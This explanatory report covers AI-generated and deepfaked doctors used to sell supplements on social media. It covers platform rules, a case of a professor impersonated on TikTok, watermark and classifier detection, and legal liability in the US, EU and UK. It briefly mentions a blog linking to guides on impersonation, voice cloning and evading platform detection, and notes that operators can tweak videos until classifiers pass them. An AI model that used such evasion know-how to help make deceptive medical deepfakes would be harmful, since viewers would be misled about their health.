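TikTok has separate rules for accounts that impersonate real doctors and accounts that invent them. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general, reproduces the Community Guidelines that applied from 13 September 2025 to 23 September 2026. They prohibit pretending to be someone else, which covers impersonating a real doctor, unless the account's display name makes clear that it is a fan or parody account. Invented doctors fall under a ban on pretending to be "a fake person or organization with the goal of misleading people".

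| TikTok rule | Impersonated doctor | Invented doctor | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pretending to be someone else | Yes | No | Removal |
| No pretending to be a fake person in order to mislead | No | Yes | Removal |
| No AI copies of private individuals without consent | Yes | No | Removal |
| No AI videos of public figures endorsing products they never endorsed | Yes, if well known | No | Removal |
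| No health misinformation that could cause significant harm | Depends on the advice | Depends on the advice | Removal |
| No recommending of health misinformation that could cause moderate harm | Depends on the advice | Depends on the advice | Video stays up |
| Label for realistic AI-generated people | Yes | Yes | Label, restriction or removal |

TikTok's two misinformation rules allow a lot of bad health advice to stay up. TikTok removes false health claims that could lead to serious injury or death, for example by discouraging professional care for a life-threatening condition. It leaves up false claims that could do only moderate harm, such as those about treating a cold, but keeps them out of the For You feed, its main stream of suggested videos. A fake surgeon who tells heart patients to stop taking their statins should fall under the first rule. One who recommends turmeric for sore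 knees probably falls under the second, so TikTok has a stronger reason to remove him for his false identity than for his advice.

The guidelines also treat products marketed for weight loss or muscle gain as regulated substances, which only certain business accounts and TikTok Shop sellers may promote. This applies whether the doctor is real or fake.

A rewritten version of the guidelines took effect on 24 September 2026. Its clause on AI still requires clear labels on realistic people and scenes, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement*, part of a database that tracks companies' terms.

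Meta's policy on authentic identity lets it restrict or disable accounts that misrepresent who they are in order to mislead people, according to Maldita.es. The wording is broad enough to include an invented doctor. A Meta spokesperson also said the company does not permit accounts that "make misleading claims about health", Polskie Radio reports. But Meta kept the profile of Paco del Campo, the AI-generated countryman with over a million followers, even though his videos had no AI label. Meta seems to apply the policy more narrowly than the wording suggests.

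Google, which owns YouTube, told Full Fact that videos must follow its Community Guidelines however they are made, so using AI is not in itself a violation. Sumter writes that YouTube also appears to have expanded enforcement of its Inauthentic Content policy in 2026. YouTube can also refuse, under separate payment rules, to pay for AI personas who give medical advice, which can remove much of an operator's income while leaving the video online.

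### Six weeks to remove a fake professor

On 11 August 2025, a colleague at the University of Liverpool e-mailed Professor David Taylor-Robinson to ask, "Are you aware you are on TikTok?" Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor who studies inequality, doesn't use TikTok and didn't know he appeared there.

Somebody altered footage of a professor speaking at a Public Health England conference about the health divide between the north and south of England. In the altered video, he talked about "thermometer leg", supposedly a menopause symptom in which women who get too hot at night stick a leg out from under the blanket. At the end, the fake professor recommended a probiotic from Wellness Nest, a US supplement company, and directed viewers to a link in the account's profile. Other videos used footage of his appearance before a parliamentary committee that May.

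The university's communications team reported the content, and TikTok replied that it had found no violations. Taylor-Robinson and his children then reported the posts themselves. A couple of days later, TikTok told them that the videos did break its rules. It restricted the videos' visibility and stopped recommending them, but didn't take them down.

The Health Foundation, a British charity that funds some of Full Fact's work, heard about the case and contacted the fact-checkers on his behalf. Full Fact wrote to TikTok on 24 September, more than six weeks after the colleague's e-mail. TikTok then permanently banned the account, @better_healthy_life. By then the thermometer leg video had more than 365,000 views, 459 comments and 2,878 bookmarks. One commenter wrote that the products sounded good but expensive.

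TikTok blamed a moderation error for the delay and said it had eventually removed the posts for impersonation and misinformation. The second of its three decisions is the strangest, because TikTok had already accepted that the videos broke its rules. It usually responds to moderately harmful misinformation by reducing its visibility. Perhaps a moderator considered only the video's claims about menopause and did not check whether the professor had made them.

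Reviewing the whole account would have revealed much more than judging one video at a time. Its profile had eight videos of Duncan Selbie, the former chief executive of Public Health England, apparently based on a talk at the same conference. Selbie called one "an amazing imitation", though he thought the content was "total nonsense". Another video seemed to be a crude deepfake of the Russian economist Natalia Zubarevich discussing menopause in both an American and a British accent.

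Full Fact found similar videos with links to Wellness Nest on other platforms. Google added "altered or synthetic content" labels to those on the YouTube account that Full Fact had reported. Meta replied that it removes harmful misinformation, including posts that promote miracle cures, but Full Fact could see no action against the accounts and posts when it published its article in December. X had not replied by then. A seller could therefore lose an account on one platform and keep using similar videos on the others.

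### Wellness Nest's denial

Wellness Nest told Full Fact that "these affiliate accounts are 100% unaffiliated" with the company. It does pay people to share links to its website, and some links on the deepfake accounts contained "?ref=" followed by a code, as affiliate links often do. Full Fact could not establish whether these codes belonged to a formal affiliate programme.

The company had already published a statement in July 2025, after the French newspaper *20 Minutes* reported on deepfakes of prominent French people with links to its products. It said it had never used AI-generated content and that its affiliates had to follow strict rules against exaggerated claims. It also said that it asked creators to take content down when it found violations, but that it was a small team and could not monitor affiliates around the world.

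Both statements could be true if the people behind the deepfakes never joined the programme. In that case, it is hard to see why they would advertise its products unless they expected someone else to pay them. Wellness Nest should be able to settle this by looking up the codes.

Full Fact asked Wellness Nest whether the links were part of the programme and whether they had led to any sales. It also asked how the company enforces its rules and whether it had dropped any affiliates for posting deepfakes. Wellness Nest did not answer these questions or say whether it knew about a blog that explains how to earn money from the company with deepfake videos. The blog links to supposed guides to choosing whom to impersonate, copying voices and getting around the platforms' detection systems. It may have no connection to Wellness Nest, but it suggests that at least one outsider thought the company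 would pay for sales made through deepfakes.

### What 99.3% leaves out

TikTok told Science Feedback that 99.3% of the violating content it removed in the third quarter of 2025 came down before anyone reported it. The figure doesn't count violating content that TikTok failed to remove, so it is consistent with the Taylor-Robinson videos staying online for six weeks that quarter.

Readers can learn little from this about the videos that remain. Suppose, for example, that two platforms each have 10,000 videos that break the rules.

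| | Platform A | Platform B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed before any report | 993 | 8,937 |
| Removed after a report | 7 | 63 |
| Still online | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Proactive share of removals | 99.3% | 99.3% |

Platform A misses 90% of the violating videos and Platform B misses 10%, but both can truthfully report 99.3%.

Worse moderation can even raise the proactive share. If Platform A's moderators wrongly rejected six of the seven reports that led to removals, as TikTok's rejected the university's first report, six more videos would stay up, but the proactive share would rise to 99.9% (993 of 994).

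The 99.3% also combines different kinds of content. TikTok uses fully automatic removal for the clearest violations, such as nudity, while misinformation often needs a specialist moderator or an outside fact-checker. TikTok's proactive figure for misinformation is more relevant to fake doctors. It was slightly lower, at more than 98%, but has the same weakness.

Another TikTok figure better reflects what viewers see. Over 96% of the content that TikTok's automated systems removed in 2024 had no views when it came down. Removing a dangerous video before anyone watches it prevents harm, so this is a real achievement. But the figure excludes videos that the software missed and people had to report. Automated systems made over 85% of removals, according to TikTok (2025).

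TikTok also says it removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026 and has labelled over 3 billion videos as AI-generated (黃, 2026, *TikTok投入逾400萬美元 擴大AI素養教育並測試新一代垃圾內容偵測系統*). These totals don't show how many such accounts and videos it misses.

### Watermarks, provenance records and classifiers

Some AI tools leave a watermark in their videos that can help identify them as AI-generated. Maldita.es used Google's Gemini to check the Facebook video in which "Dr Alejandro Gómez" says that four fruits starve cancer cells, and Gemini found a SynthID watermark. Such a watermark is strong evidence that a video is AI-generated, but not finding one proves very little, because the video might come from another company's tool.

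Digital Watch's *TikTok launches new tools to manage AI-generated content* describes TikTok's test of invisible watermarks in videos made with its AI tools and in uploads that arrive with a provenance record. Hutchinson's (2026) *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* describes a public checker that the company opened in November 2026. Anyone can upload a picture or video, even without a TikTok account, to see whether it was made or edited with TikTok's AI features. The checker may find no match for a fake doctor made with a different app, and someone could wrongly conclude that the doctor is real.

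A provenance record is information attached to a file that describes how the file was made. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee TikTok joined in 2026. If an AI tool attaches such a record to a video, TikTok can read it and label the video automatically. But some tools attach nothing, and filming or recording the screen creates a new file without the record.

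A classifier, which is a program trained on real and AI-generated examples, can estimate how likely a new video is to be AI-generated without the toolmaker's help. Science Feedback used one called Hive on the TikTok doctors, and it generally rated the speech as highly likely to be artificial. Checking the voice is especially useful when a video impersonates a real doctor, since most of the picture may come from a genuine recording. But classifiers can flag real videos and miss AI-generated ones, and operators can keep changing a video until it passes.

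None of these methods can be used to verify that a doctor exists, but the account itself can provide better clues. Maldita.es suggests that Instagram look more closely at accounts with "Dr" in the username, a stethoscope in the profile picture, or links to products labeled as not meant to treat disease. Of the 25 self-styled doctors it studied there, 96% had accounts less than a year old and 44% had changed their names. Many real doctors also have new accounts, so these signs are better suited to selecting accounts for human review than to removing them automatically.

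TikTok said in July that it would test a system to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, money or medicine, according to *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (Southern, 2026). On 1 October, 黃 still described the test as a few weeks away.

TikTok's other new tool, likeness detection, looks for copies of a creator's face. It could help Dr. Karan Rajan, who has 5.3 million followers on TikTok, but may be less useful to someone like Taylor-Robinson, who has no account. When the doctor is invented, there is no real person's face to protect.

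### Labels that uploaders can switch off

YouTube announced in 2026 that it would label videos it believes are AI-generated. Sumter checked the 68 channels in his collection with more than a million views and found that 41% (about 28) had no label or had disabled it. He selected the channels because they belonged to a network of fake medical channels, so 41% is not an estimate for AI videos on YouTube in general.

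The two groups within the 41% need different solutions. If YouTube failed to recognise a video as AI-generated, it needs better detection. If it recognised the video but the uploader then switched off the label, YouTube could stop uploaders from doing so. Sumter doesn't say how many channels belonged to each group.

About 40 of the 68 channels had a label, but they were still online and giving medical advice. Labels can reduce belief in what a fake doctor says, though the experiments on warnings suggest that many viewers would still be convinced. "60+ Health", for example, has a "Created with AI" label on YouTube, but viewers can't tell from the label that Dr Stevens isn't a real doctor.

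TikTok also lets people choose how much AI content they see. *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) introduced the control as a test. It should work well for people who are tired of AI videos, but someone who believes that Dr. Claire is a real surgeon has little reason to look for it. The control can also only reduce videos that TikTok has recognised as AI.

### How did AI characters get Meta's blue badge?

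Meta Verified is a paid subscription that puts a blue badge next to a user's name. Applicants normally have to submit photo identification, use a profile name that matches their legal name and show their own face in the profile picture. AI-generated characters cannot meet these requirements, but Maldita.es found badges on 25 accounts featuring them, including the account of Baba Matryona, the AI-generated healer from a Siberian village.

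Meta's rules may offer a way around the identity check. In some cases, Meta can verify people through their activity on its platforms, including how long they have used a name and how complete their profiles are. Most of the 25 characters had matching profiles on Facebook and Threads, so they might have qualified. A real person could also get the badge and later switch to an AI character's name and picture, although Meta is supposed to review such changes. Maldita.es' *Verified scams* (2026) describes a third method, in which scammers take over verified accounts from their owners. Only Meta can say which of these happened.

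The badge can increase an account's reach as well as its credibility. Meta advertises "search optimisation" and greater visibility as benefits for subscribers. It restricts the standard benefits to "personal, non-commercial purposes", but these accounts were selling supplements through Amazon. Some of their posts had the hashtag #syntheticperformer, so Meta could have found them with a text search.

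The problem extends well beyond health. *Verified scams* counted 170 Facebook accounts with badges that published more than 67,000 fraudulent ads in Europe in the first three months of 2026, an average of nearly 400 each. One account impersonated the footballer Lewis Miley.

Meta told Maldita.es that it had acted against some accounts in the separate group of 25 self-styled doctors, three of whom had badges. In the published statement, Meta didn't say how many accounts it had acted against or how those three had passed an identity check.

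### Do the platforms profit from the fakes?

Critics argue that platforms tolerate these accounts because they earn money from them. The argument is strongest for advertisements, which platforms are paid to show and can review before they appear. *Social media platforms are failing to block dubious health ads*, by the British consumer group Which?, reports that advertisements on Facebook and Instagram impersonated doctors and falsely claimed the support of medical bodies. Some sellers may have taken customers' money without delivering anything.

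The deepfake of Dr. Karan Rajan was also a paid advertisement. Rajan asked the account running it, "Healthy Life UK", to stop using his likeness, but it blocked him. TikTok's advertising rules already prohibited deceptive claims, and its *Misleading and false content* policy also bans visual tricks that manipulate people into responding to an advertisement. However, EBU Spotlight noted in April 2025 that the British section of TikTok's health advertising rules did not specifically mention supplements, unlike the sections for some other countries.

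A test by the campaign group Global Witness shows how advertisements can get past such rules. Before the 2024 European elections, it submitted 16 advertisements with false election information to TikTok, which approved all of them. Global Witness withdrew them before the public could see them. TikTok said its software had correctly flagged all 16, but a human moderator had then approved them by mistake. These should have been easy to reject, because TikTok bans all political advertising. An advertisement in which a fake doctor recommends capsules may be harder to catch, because it looks much more like an ordinary one.

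Global Witness repeated the test before Ireland's general election that November. TikTok approved more than half of the false advertisements in Irish and more than a fifth of those in English. Reviewers may be weaker in less widely used languages, which would also make fake doctors harder to catch, since Maldita.es found them speaking 33 languages on YouTube.

Amazon also earns money when these accounts sell something. It does not let creators earn commission from false or deceptive content, but the 25 accounts with blue badges used its affiliate links. Maldita.es says Amazon pays commission only after a product has shipped, so the advertising costs it nothing if nobody buys. One of the promoted products, Soursop Bitters, sold 70,000 bottles in June 2026, though it is unclear how many of those sales came from the AI accounts.

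This income gives the companies less reason to act quickly, but it doesn't show that they keep fake doctors on purpose. The subscriptions for 25 badges are worth almost nothing to Meta, and the badges are more likely the result of poor checking. Advertising matters more because a single network, such as Kilo grupė's, can buy hundreds of millions of impressions. Records of how soon a platform stops an advertisement after a complaint, and whether it keeps the money, would be better evidence of its motives than the income alone.

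### What toolmakers can do

Google makes the video generator Veo, developed the SynthID watermark and owns YouTube, so it is well placed to recognise videos made with its own tools when someone uploads them there. Facebook and TikTok would need reliable access to Google's detector to check every upload for these videos, and Google would need access to other companies' detectors to recognise videos made with their tools.

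Toolmakers such as HeyGen, which makes avatars, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, can also require proof of consent before copying a person's face or voice. A good check would make it harder to copy someone like Taylor-Robinson, but it would not prevent invented doctors, because there is nobody to ask. The actors behind stock avatars may have agreed to let customers use their faces without knowing that a customer would present them as gynaecologists.

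An avatar company has one advantage over the platforms because it receives the script before the video is made. If the script has a stock avatar introduce herself as a surgeon with 20 years of experience, the company knows the claim is false without having to assess her medical advice. It could ask the customer which real doctor is responsible for the advice, a question a hospital could easily answer.

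This would work less well when operators use several tools. Harry Chang used Veo for the pictures and ElevenLabs for the voice in his Rosabella video. In such cases, the voice company may receive the script without seeing that the speaker is dressed as a doctor, and the video company, which can see that, may not get the whole script.

### Mistaken removals

The platforms' best defence is the size of the task. TikTok has more than a billion users and moderates content in over 70 languages. At that scale, even an accurate classifier would flag many genuine videos. Suppose one health video in 100 has a fake doctor, and a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If TikTok automatically removed every flagged video, it would take down 9,500 fakes and 9,900 genuine videos out of every million health videos.

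Platforms already penalise some legitimate content by mistake. Sumter writes that YouTube's expanded enforcement against AI slop appears to have hurt some legitimate channels, though he gives no number. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) reports that TikTok removed a video the organisation had made to highlight misinformation and rejected its appeal. After Full Fact complained publicly, TikTok reinstated the video and cited a moderation error.

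People who expose fake doctors are particularly at risk of having their posts flagged by mistake, because they often show the videos they are criticising. Rajan's warning to his followers included part of the deepfake advertisement. TikTok uses software that looks for close copies of videos it has already removed. This is a good way to stop an operator from reposting the same fake, but it could also flag Rajan's warning unless a moderator looks at the context.

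KevinMD's *Scammers stole my doctor identity on Facebook* (2025), an opinion article by an impersonated physician, proposes that platforms verify doctors, have people review decisions about medical accounts, and report quarterly on how many impersonation complaints they receive and what they do about them. Those reports would be more useful than TikTok's 99.3% figure because they would include complaints that the platform rejected.

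Checking credentials would also spare moderators some difficult medical judgements. Experts can reasonably disagree about the best blood pressure for a frail 90-year-old, but a medical register should show whether the person giving the advice has a licence. The platform would have to check that the licensed doctor controls the account, or an impersonator could pass by using the doctor's name. It would also need to work with registers in many countries, and real doctors would have to do some paperwork.

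Operators could respond by leaving out the title, as whoever runs "Felipe Nutrition" already does. That account has more than 650,000 followers on Instagram.

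## Is it legal to advertise with a doctor who does not exist?

Advertising a health product with an invented doctor is usually illegal in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Most of the laws it breaks predate AI avatars and apply because the doctor's credentials or claims are false. Deciding who is responsible is harder, since several people and companies may each have supplied part of the advertisement.

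Suppose a TikTok video shows an AI-generated man in a white coat who does not depict any real doctor. The video has no AI label. The man says a powder cures high blood pressure, and a link takes viewers to a shop. The powder's seller pays the video's maker a commission on each sale. A toolmaker supplied the avatar.

| | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maker | Liable for deceptive advertising | Breaks the ban on citing a doctor's recommendation |
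| Seller | Liable for claims made on its behalf | Liable for claims made on its behalf |
| Platform | Usually protected, even after a complaint | Protected until it knows about the illegal video |
| Toolmaker | Usually not liable for an ordinary avatar tool | Must put a machine-readable mark in the video |

### The claim about blood pressure

In the United States, the seller could not use this claim even if a real cardiologist made it. According to the FDA, disease claims need prior approval, which only approved drugs and certain foods can get. Legally, a company that sells a powder as a cure for high blood pressure is selling an unapproved drug.

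The seller could lawfully make a weaker claim. FDA's *Structure/Function Claims* gives "fiber maintains bowel regularity" as an example of a claim that needs no approval, though the manufacturer must have evidence for such a claim and notify the agency of the wording. "Supports healthy circulation" might therefore be legal on the powder's label.

The FDA is mainly responsible for labels, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for advertisements. The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* explains that health claims need "competent and reliable scientific evidence", and that the agency judges an advertisement by its overall impression. Pictures of doctors in white coats looking through microscopes can imply that a product has passed clinical tests, even if nobody says so.

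Supplement sellers often add a notice that the product is not meant to treat or cure any disease. In the FTC staff's view, this notice does not prevent an unsupported disease claim from being deceptive. For example, they consider an advertisement that says a herbal supplement treats diabetes deceptive if there is no good evidence for the claim, even if the notice is prominent.

### Is there really no federal law?

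Advertising with the powder doctor is illegal, even though no federal statute specifically bans avatars from advertisements or requires a label on them. In an article about the Times investigation, McEvoy wrote that no federal law limits the use of simulated people in advertising. That is true in this narrow sense, but readers could easily take it to mean that advertising with the powder doctor is legal.

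The FTC Act bans deceptive practices, and the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) apply that ban to endorsements. The guides define an endorser as a party that is *or appears to be* a person, group or institution. If an advertisement presents the endorser as an expert, the endorser must have that expertise and must have examined the product as thoroughly as someone in that field normally would. The powder doctor has no qualifications and has not examined the product.

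The FTC staff's health guidance includes a less clear-cut example, an infomercial featuring a "Doctor" who runs a sports clinic. She has a doctorate in psychology and is a trained physical therapist, but isn't licensed to practise medicine. The staff consider the advertisement likely to be deceptive, partly because it overstates her qualifications. It would be much easier to show that an advertisement featuring an avatar with no training was deceptive. However, the Guides and the guidance are not law, so the FTC would still have to prove deception under the Act.

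The FTC has also pursued invented medical endorsements without relying on an AI-specific law. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes a case in which the agency alleged that supplement marketers in the United States and Canada had fabricated testimonials from doctors and consumers. The proposed order included a judgment of more than $38.1 million, although the FTC expected to collect much less.

An AI label alone would not make the powder video legal, because the powder doesn't cure high blood pressure. The label itself might also be inadequate. Under the Guides, a disclosure in an advertisement that targets older people is judged from their point of view, including that of people with poorer sight or hearing.

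A company can still use an avatar honestly. Under the Guides, an announcer who plainly speaks for the company is not an endorser, so a synthetic presenter could read accurate information about a powder. But a vice-president of the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own watchdog, pointed out in MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) that an avatar "cannot have used a product and experienced its benefits".

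### A fake testimonial or a fake expert?

The FTC also has a specific rule against fake reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024. Courts can impose civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation on businesses that knowingly break it. The rule is a valuable addition to the general ban because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC could not use one of its main court procedures to recover money from companies that deceive people.

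The rule bans testimonials that misrepresent whether the person giving them exists, according to the law firm ZwillGen, but it may not cover invented doctors. It covers consumers and celebrities, and FTC staff describe a testimonial as coming from someone who has bought, used or otherwise had experience with the product.

The powder doctor's exact words could therefore matter. If he says, "I take this every morning and my blood pressure is normal," he is giving a false account of a customer's experience, and the rule very probably applies. If he says only that the powder cures high blood pressure, he is speaking as an expert, and the rule may not apply. A line such as "my patients love it" is somewhere in between. All three versions would still be deceptive under the FTC Act.

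The rule could apply more easily to ads that impersonate a real doctor. The staff say it forbids using a celebrity's avatar without permission to praise a product, if reasonable consumers would think the celebrity really gave the testimonial. They count influencers and people who have been in the news as well known, so the rule could cover a deepfake of Dr. Karan Rajan.

The rule gives consumers and competitors no right to sue. Humann therefore had to base its lawsuit against Ambrosia on false advertising law.

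### Can the seller blame the maker?

A seller who never saw the powder video can still be liable for it. Under the Guides, advertisers are responsible for their endorsers' misleading claims, sometimes even when the endorser is not liable. Advertisers should tell endorsers what they may say, check what they post and act when they find a problem. Doing this well makes FTC action less likely but doesn't guarantee immunity.

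The health guidance applies this to a blogger whom a company pays to review its supplement. The company makes no claim about acid reflux, but the blogger writes that the product cures it, and the company is liable for her claim. A commission on sales is also a payment, so a seller would struggle to argue that its affiliates are just enthusiastic customers. The seller would be in a much better position if a stranger had linked to the powder without any arrangement.

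Intermediaries can be liable too. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld an order for LeadClick to pay $11.9 million over fake news sites that promoted weight-loss supplements. LeadClick managed affiliates for the supplement seller, and some of them had built the sites, using invented reporters who had supposedly tried the products. LeadClick did not write the sites, but it knew about them, paid the affiliates and sometimes told them what to change. The decision suggests that a company that coaches makers of fake doctor videos on a private chat server could also be liable.

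The law is less clear when the fake doctor sells nothing. FTC staff give the example of a book called "The Miracle Cancer Cure", whose author has no connection to any seller of the herb it recommends. They consider the book non-commercial speech, outside the agency's authority over advertising. A YouTuber who uses a fake surgeon to recommend celery, and earns only a share of advertising revenue, might argue that the videos are non-commercial speech too. The FTC could reply that the YouTuber invented the surgeon to attract paying advertisers, which the book's author didn't do, but this would be harder to argue than the case against the powder video.

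### New York's law on synthetic performers

New York's law applies even if everything in the advertisement is true. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires advertisers to disclose conspicuously that an advertisement contains a "synthetic performer". This means a digitally created figure that looks like a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real one. The definition fits an invented doctor well but excludes a recognisable imitation of a real doctor.

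The law took effect on 9 June 2026, and Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) calls it the first state law of its kind. It applies to any company whose advertisements reach people in New York, wherever it is headquartered, according to Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026).

The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. A single fine is small beside the $67,420 that Harry Chang says he made from one Rosabella video. But if a firm that makes videos for $10 each put out 100 of them unlabelled, and each counted as a violation, it would owe $496,000.

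The commission arrangement may create a loophole. The duty applies only to someone who deals in a product or service, "produces or creates" the advertisement, and actually knows about the synthetic performer. The powder's seller did not make the video, and the video's maker, who knows about the avatar, does not sell the powder. A court might decide that the maker deals in a service by selling promotional work, but the law requires the advertisement to be about that service. A similar question applies to Modern Antidote, which relies on independent creators for its Amish avatar.

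The law doesn't apply to the media that carry an advertisement, so TikTok would probably be exempt. It also gives viewers no express right to sue. According to McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law*, the state's attorney general or another state authority will probably enforce it.

*New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images* (Hilfer, 2026) warns that a presidential executive order has made it unclear whether federal law will override the state's rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so New York's requirement stands unless Congress or a court removes it.

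### Why the platform is usually safe

Section 230, a US federal law from 1996, generally prevents people from suing a platform as the publisher of something a user posted. If a viewer stopped taking her blood pressure pills because of the powder video, she could sue the maker and perhaps the seller, but a claim against TikTok for hosting it would probably fail. The protection usually applies even if someone had already reported the video. New York's law on synthetic performers expressly leaves this protection unchanged.

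The protection doesn't cover federal crimes or most intellectual property claims, and a platform can lose it by helping to create the illegal content. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest to continue a lawsuit against Meta over scam advertisements that used his image. Forrest argued that Meta's advertising software had helped shape the advertisements. The ruling did not decide whether Meta was liable.

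TikTok offers advertisers its own stock avatars, called Symphony. If the maker had used one for the powder doctor, TikTok would have supplied the avatar as well as the platform, which would weaken the argument that it only hosted somebody else's video. Courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to material that a company's own AI generates.

A company that only supplies the tool used to make the video faces less legal risk, at least from the FTC. In 2024 the agency accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews. The FTC's order restricted what Rytr could offer, but the agency set it aside in December 2025 after deciding that the original complaint did not show a violation. An avatar company could argue that its product has many honest uses, but that defence would be weaker if it advertised a ready-made "trusted doctor" for selling supplements.

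### California and the unlicensed doctor

California already makes it a crime to pose as a physician without a licence. Sumter suggests using two sections of the state's Business and Professions Code against the people behind fake AI doctors. Section 2052 covers practising medicine without a licence, and section 2054 covers using "Dr." or similar terms in an advertisement to imply that one is a physician.

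Neither offence fits the powder video perfectly. General advice to a large audience may not count as practising medicine, since the doctor doesn't examine or treat anyone in particular. Section 2054 deals with a person who implies that "he or she" is a physician, but the maker never claimed to be one, and the avatar presented as a physician is not a person. A prosecutor could answer that the maker is holding himself out as a doctor through the avatar, much as he would by signing letters "Dr. Smith". That seems reasonable, but criminal courts are often reluctant to stretch the wording of an offence.

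A California law on AI, in force since 1 January 2026, sounds as if it would solve this problem. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), or AB 489, extends the ban on false medical titles to people and companies that develop or deploy an AI system that uses such titles in its "advertising or functionality". It also forbids those systems from implying that a licensed human is providing their advice.

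The obvious target of AB 489 is a chatbot that introduces itself as a doctor, because the false title is part of a product that patients use directly. The powder video is a finished recording, and its viewers never use the AI system that made it. It also advertises a powder, not an AI system. On this reading, AB 489 doesn't apply to the video.

On the other reading, the maker "deployed" an avatar system whose function was to produce a talking doctor, and viewers received advice through it. The chapter's title, "Health Advice From Artificial Intelligence", gives this reading some support. Orrick's *California Enacts New Restrictions on Deceptive Use of Healthcare Licensing Terms* (2025) says the law is meant to protect consumers from misleading AI-generated health advice, which would include videos. Sumter considers the question open, and no court seems to have answered it.

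The boards that license each profession enforce the law. They can seek court orders to stop a violation, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. This works well against a chatbot company with an office in San Francisco, but medical boards have much less experience finding anonymous TikTok users abroad.

### What an impersonated doctor can do

If the powder video shows a real doctor's face, that doctor has legal rights that no one has when the doctor is invented. New York's civil rights law, for example, lets people sue when an advertisement uses their name, picture or voice without their written consent. Other states have similar laws, but the details vary.

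In the UK, CMS's *Deepfake 'doctors'* (2026) lists privacy, defamation and passing off as possible grounds for a claim. Passing off means misleading customers about who is behind a product or endorses it. Professor Taylor-Robinson could argue that the menopause video damaged his professional reputation. To prove defamation, he would have to show serious harm, so colleagues who immediately recognised the video as a fake might weaken his case.

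These rights help only if the doctor can find someone to sue. CMS suggests that creators and platforms could both be accountable, but a scammer could open another account long before a lawsuit ended.

### The European ban on doctors' recommendations

Article 12 of EU Regulation 1924/2006 prohibits health claims for food that refer to the recommendation of an individual doctor or health professional. Supplements count as food, so the powder video would be illegal even if the doctor were real, qualified and right about the powder. Regulation 1169/2011 also forbids claims that a food prevents, treats or cures a human disease.

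This makes a violation much easier to prove than in the United States, because a regulator doesn't have to investigate the doctor's degree or find out which software created him. But the ban applies to commercial communications, so it may not cover an invented doctor who recommends lemon juice and sells nothing.

The EU's AI Act adds duties to label AI-generated content. Toolmakers must put a machine-readable mark in the content their tools generate. Anyone who uses AI professionally to publish a deepfake must tell viewers that it is artificial. The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both duties, but EU legislators later negotiated a few extra months for makers of tools already on the market.

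The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles *existing* persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A copy of Taylor-Robinson clearly qualifies. An invented doctor resembles no existing person, so his maker could argue that the duty to tell viewers doesn't apply. New York's law has the opposite gap, since it covers invented performers but not recognisable ones. A European regulator might reply that the video falsely appears to show a real consultation or clinic, but that argument would be weaker if the powder doctor were standing in front of a plain wall.

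Under the Digital Services Act, TikTok isn't liable for an illegal video it doesn't know about, but it can become liable if it learns of the video and fails to act quickly. Someone reporting the powder video could cite the ban on doctors' recommendations, so TikTok would not need to judge the medical evidence. The Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to public health. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

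### The United Kingdom

Great Britain kept the EU ban on individual doctors' recommendations after Brexit, and the UK advertising code contains a similar rule. The Advertising Standards Authority can tell an advertiser to withdraw the powder video. It can't issue fines, but it can refer persistent offenders to Trading Standards, which enforces consumer law. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for unfair practices, including false claims that a product cures an illness.

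The Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content, but it has no general ban on false health advice to adults. The Act also makes it an offence to send a message that the sender knows is false, with the intention of causing "non-trivial" psychological or physical harm. However, the maker of the powder video intends to earn a commission. Prosecutors might show that he didn't care whether viewers stopped taking their pills, but that wouldn't prove he intended to harm them. Fraud would probably be a better charge, since it concerns dishonest gain.

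### How often do regulators act?

In health guidance published at the end of 2022, the FTC reported more than 200 cases over false or misleading health advertising since 1998. That is roughly eight a year across supplements, foods, devices and apps. The agency does not seem to have announced a case against the maker or seller behind an AI-generated doctor.

The closest recent example involves fake customers. In April 2026 the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly help children grow taller, of making unsupported claims and using fake reviews. According to Mondaq's account of the allegations, employees wrote some of the reviews, including one about a twelve-inch growth spurt in six months, and the company used bots with invented profiles to comment on its Facebook and Instagram pages. The FTC announced that the company and its two principals agreed to pay $750,000.

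This case shows that the agency will apply the testimonial rule to people who don't exist, but that it does so slowly. NutraIngredients' *FTC order in TruHeight case signals scrutiny of height claims* (2026) mentions Meta advertisements that the agency captured in November 2024, about 17 months before it brought the case. An operator could replace a fake doctor hundreds of times in that period.

Jennifer Adams, a lawyer, told NutraIngredients that the FTC had been "relatively inactive on supplement health claims in recent years". She thought it had pursued TruHeight partly because advertising to children was a priority. Mondaq notes that only two of the commission's five seats were filled at the time.

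Court orders don't always stop people either. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that when the FTC sued Amare in 2026 over its mental health supplements, the two people in charge were already under permanent injunctions against making false claims. The FTC could identify those two, but many online supplement brands are anonymous, and Sumter expects that many video makers live where American authorities would struggle to reach them.

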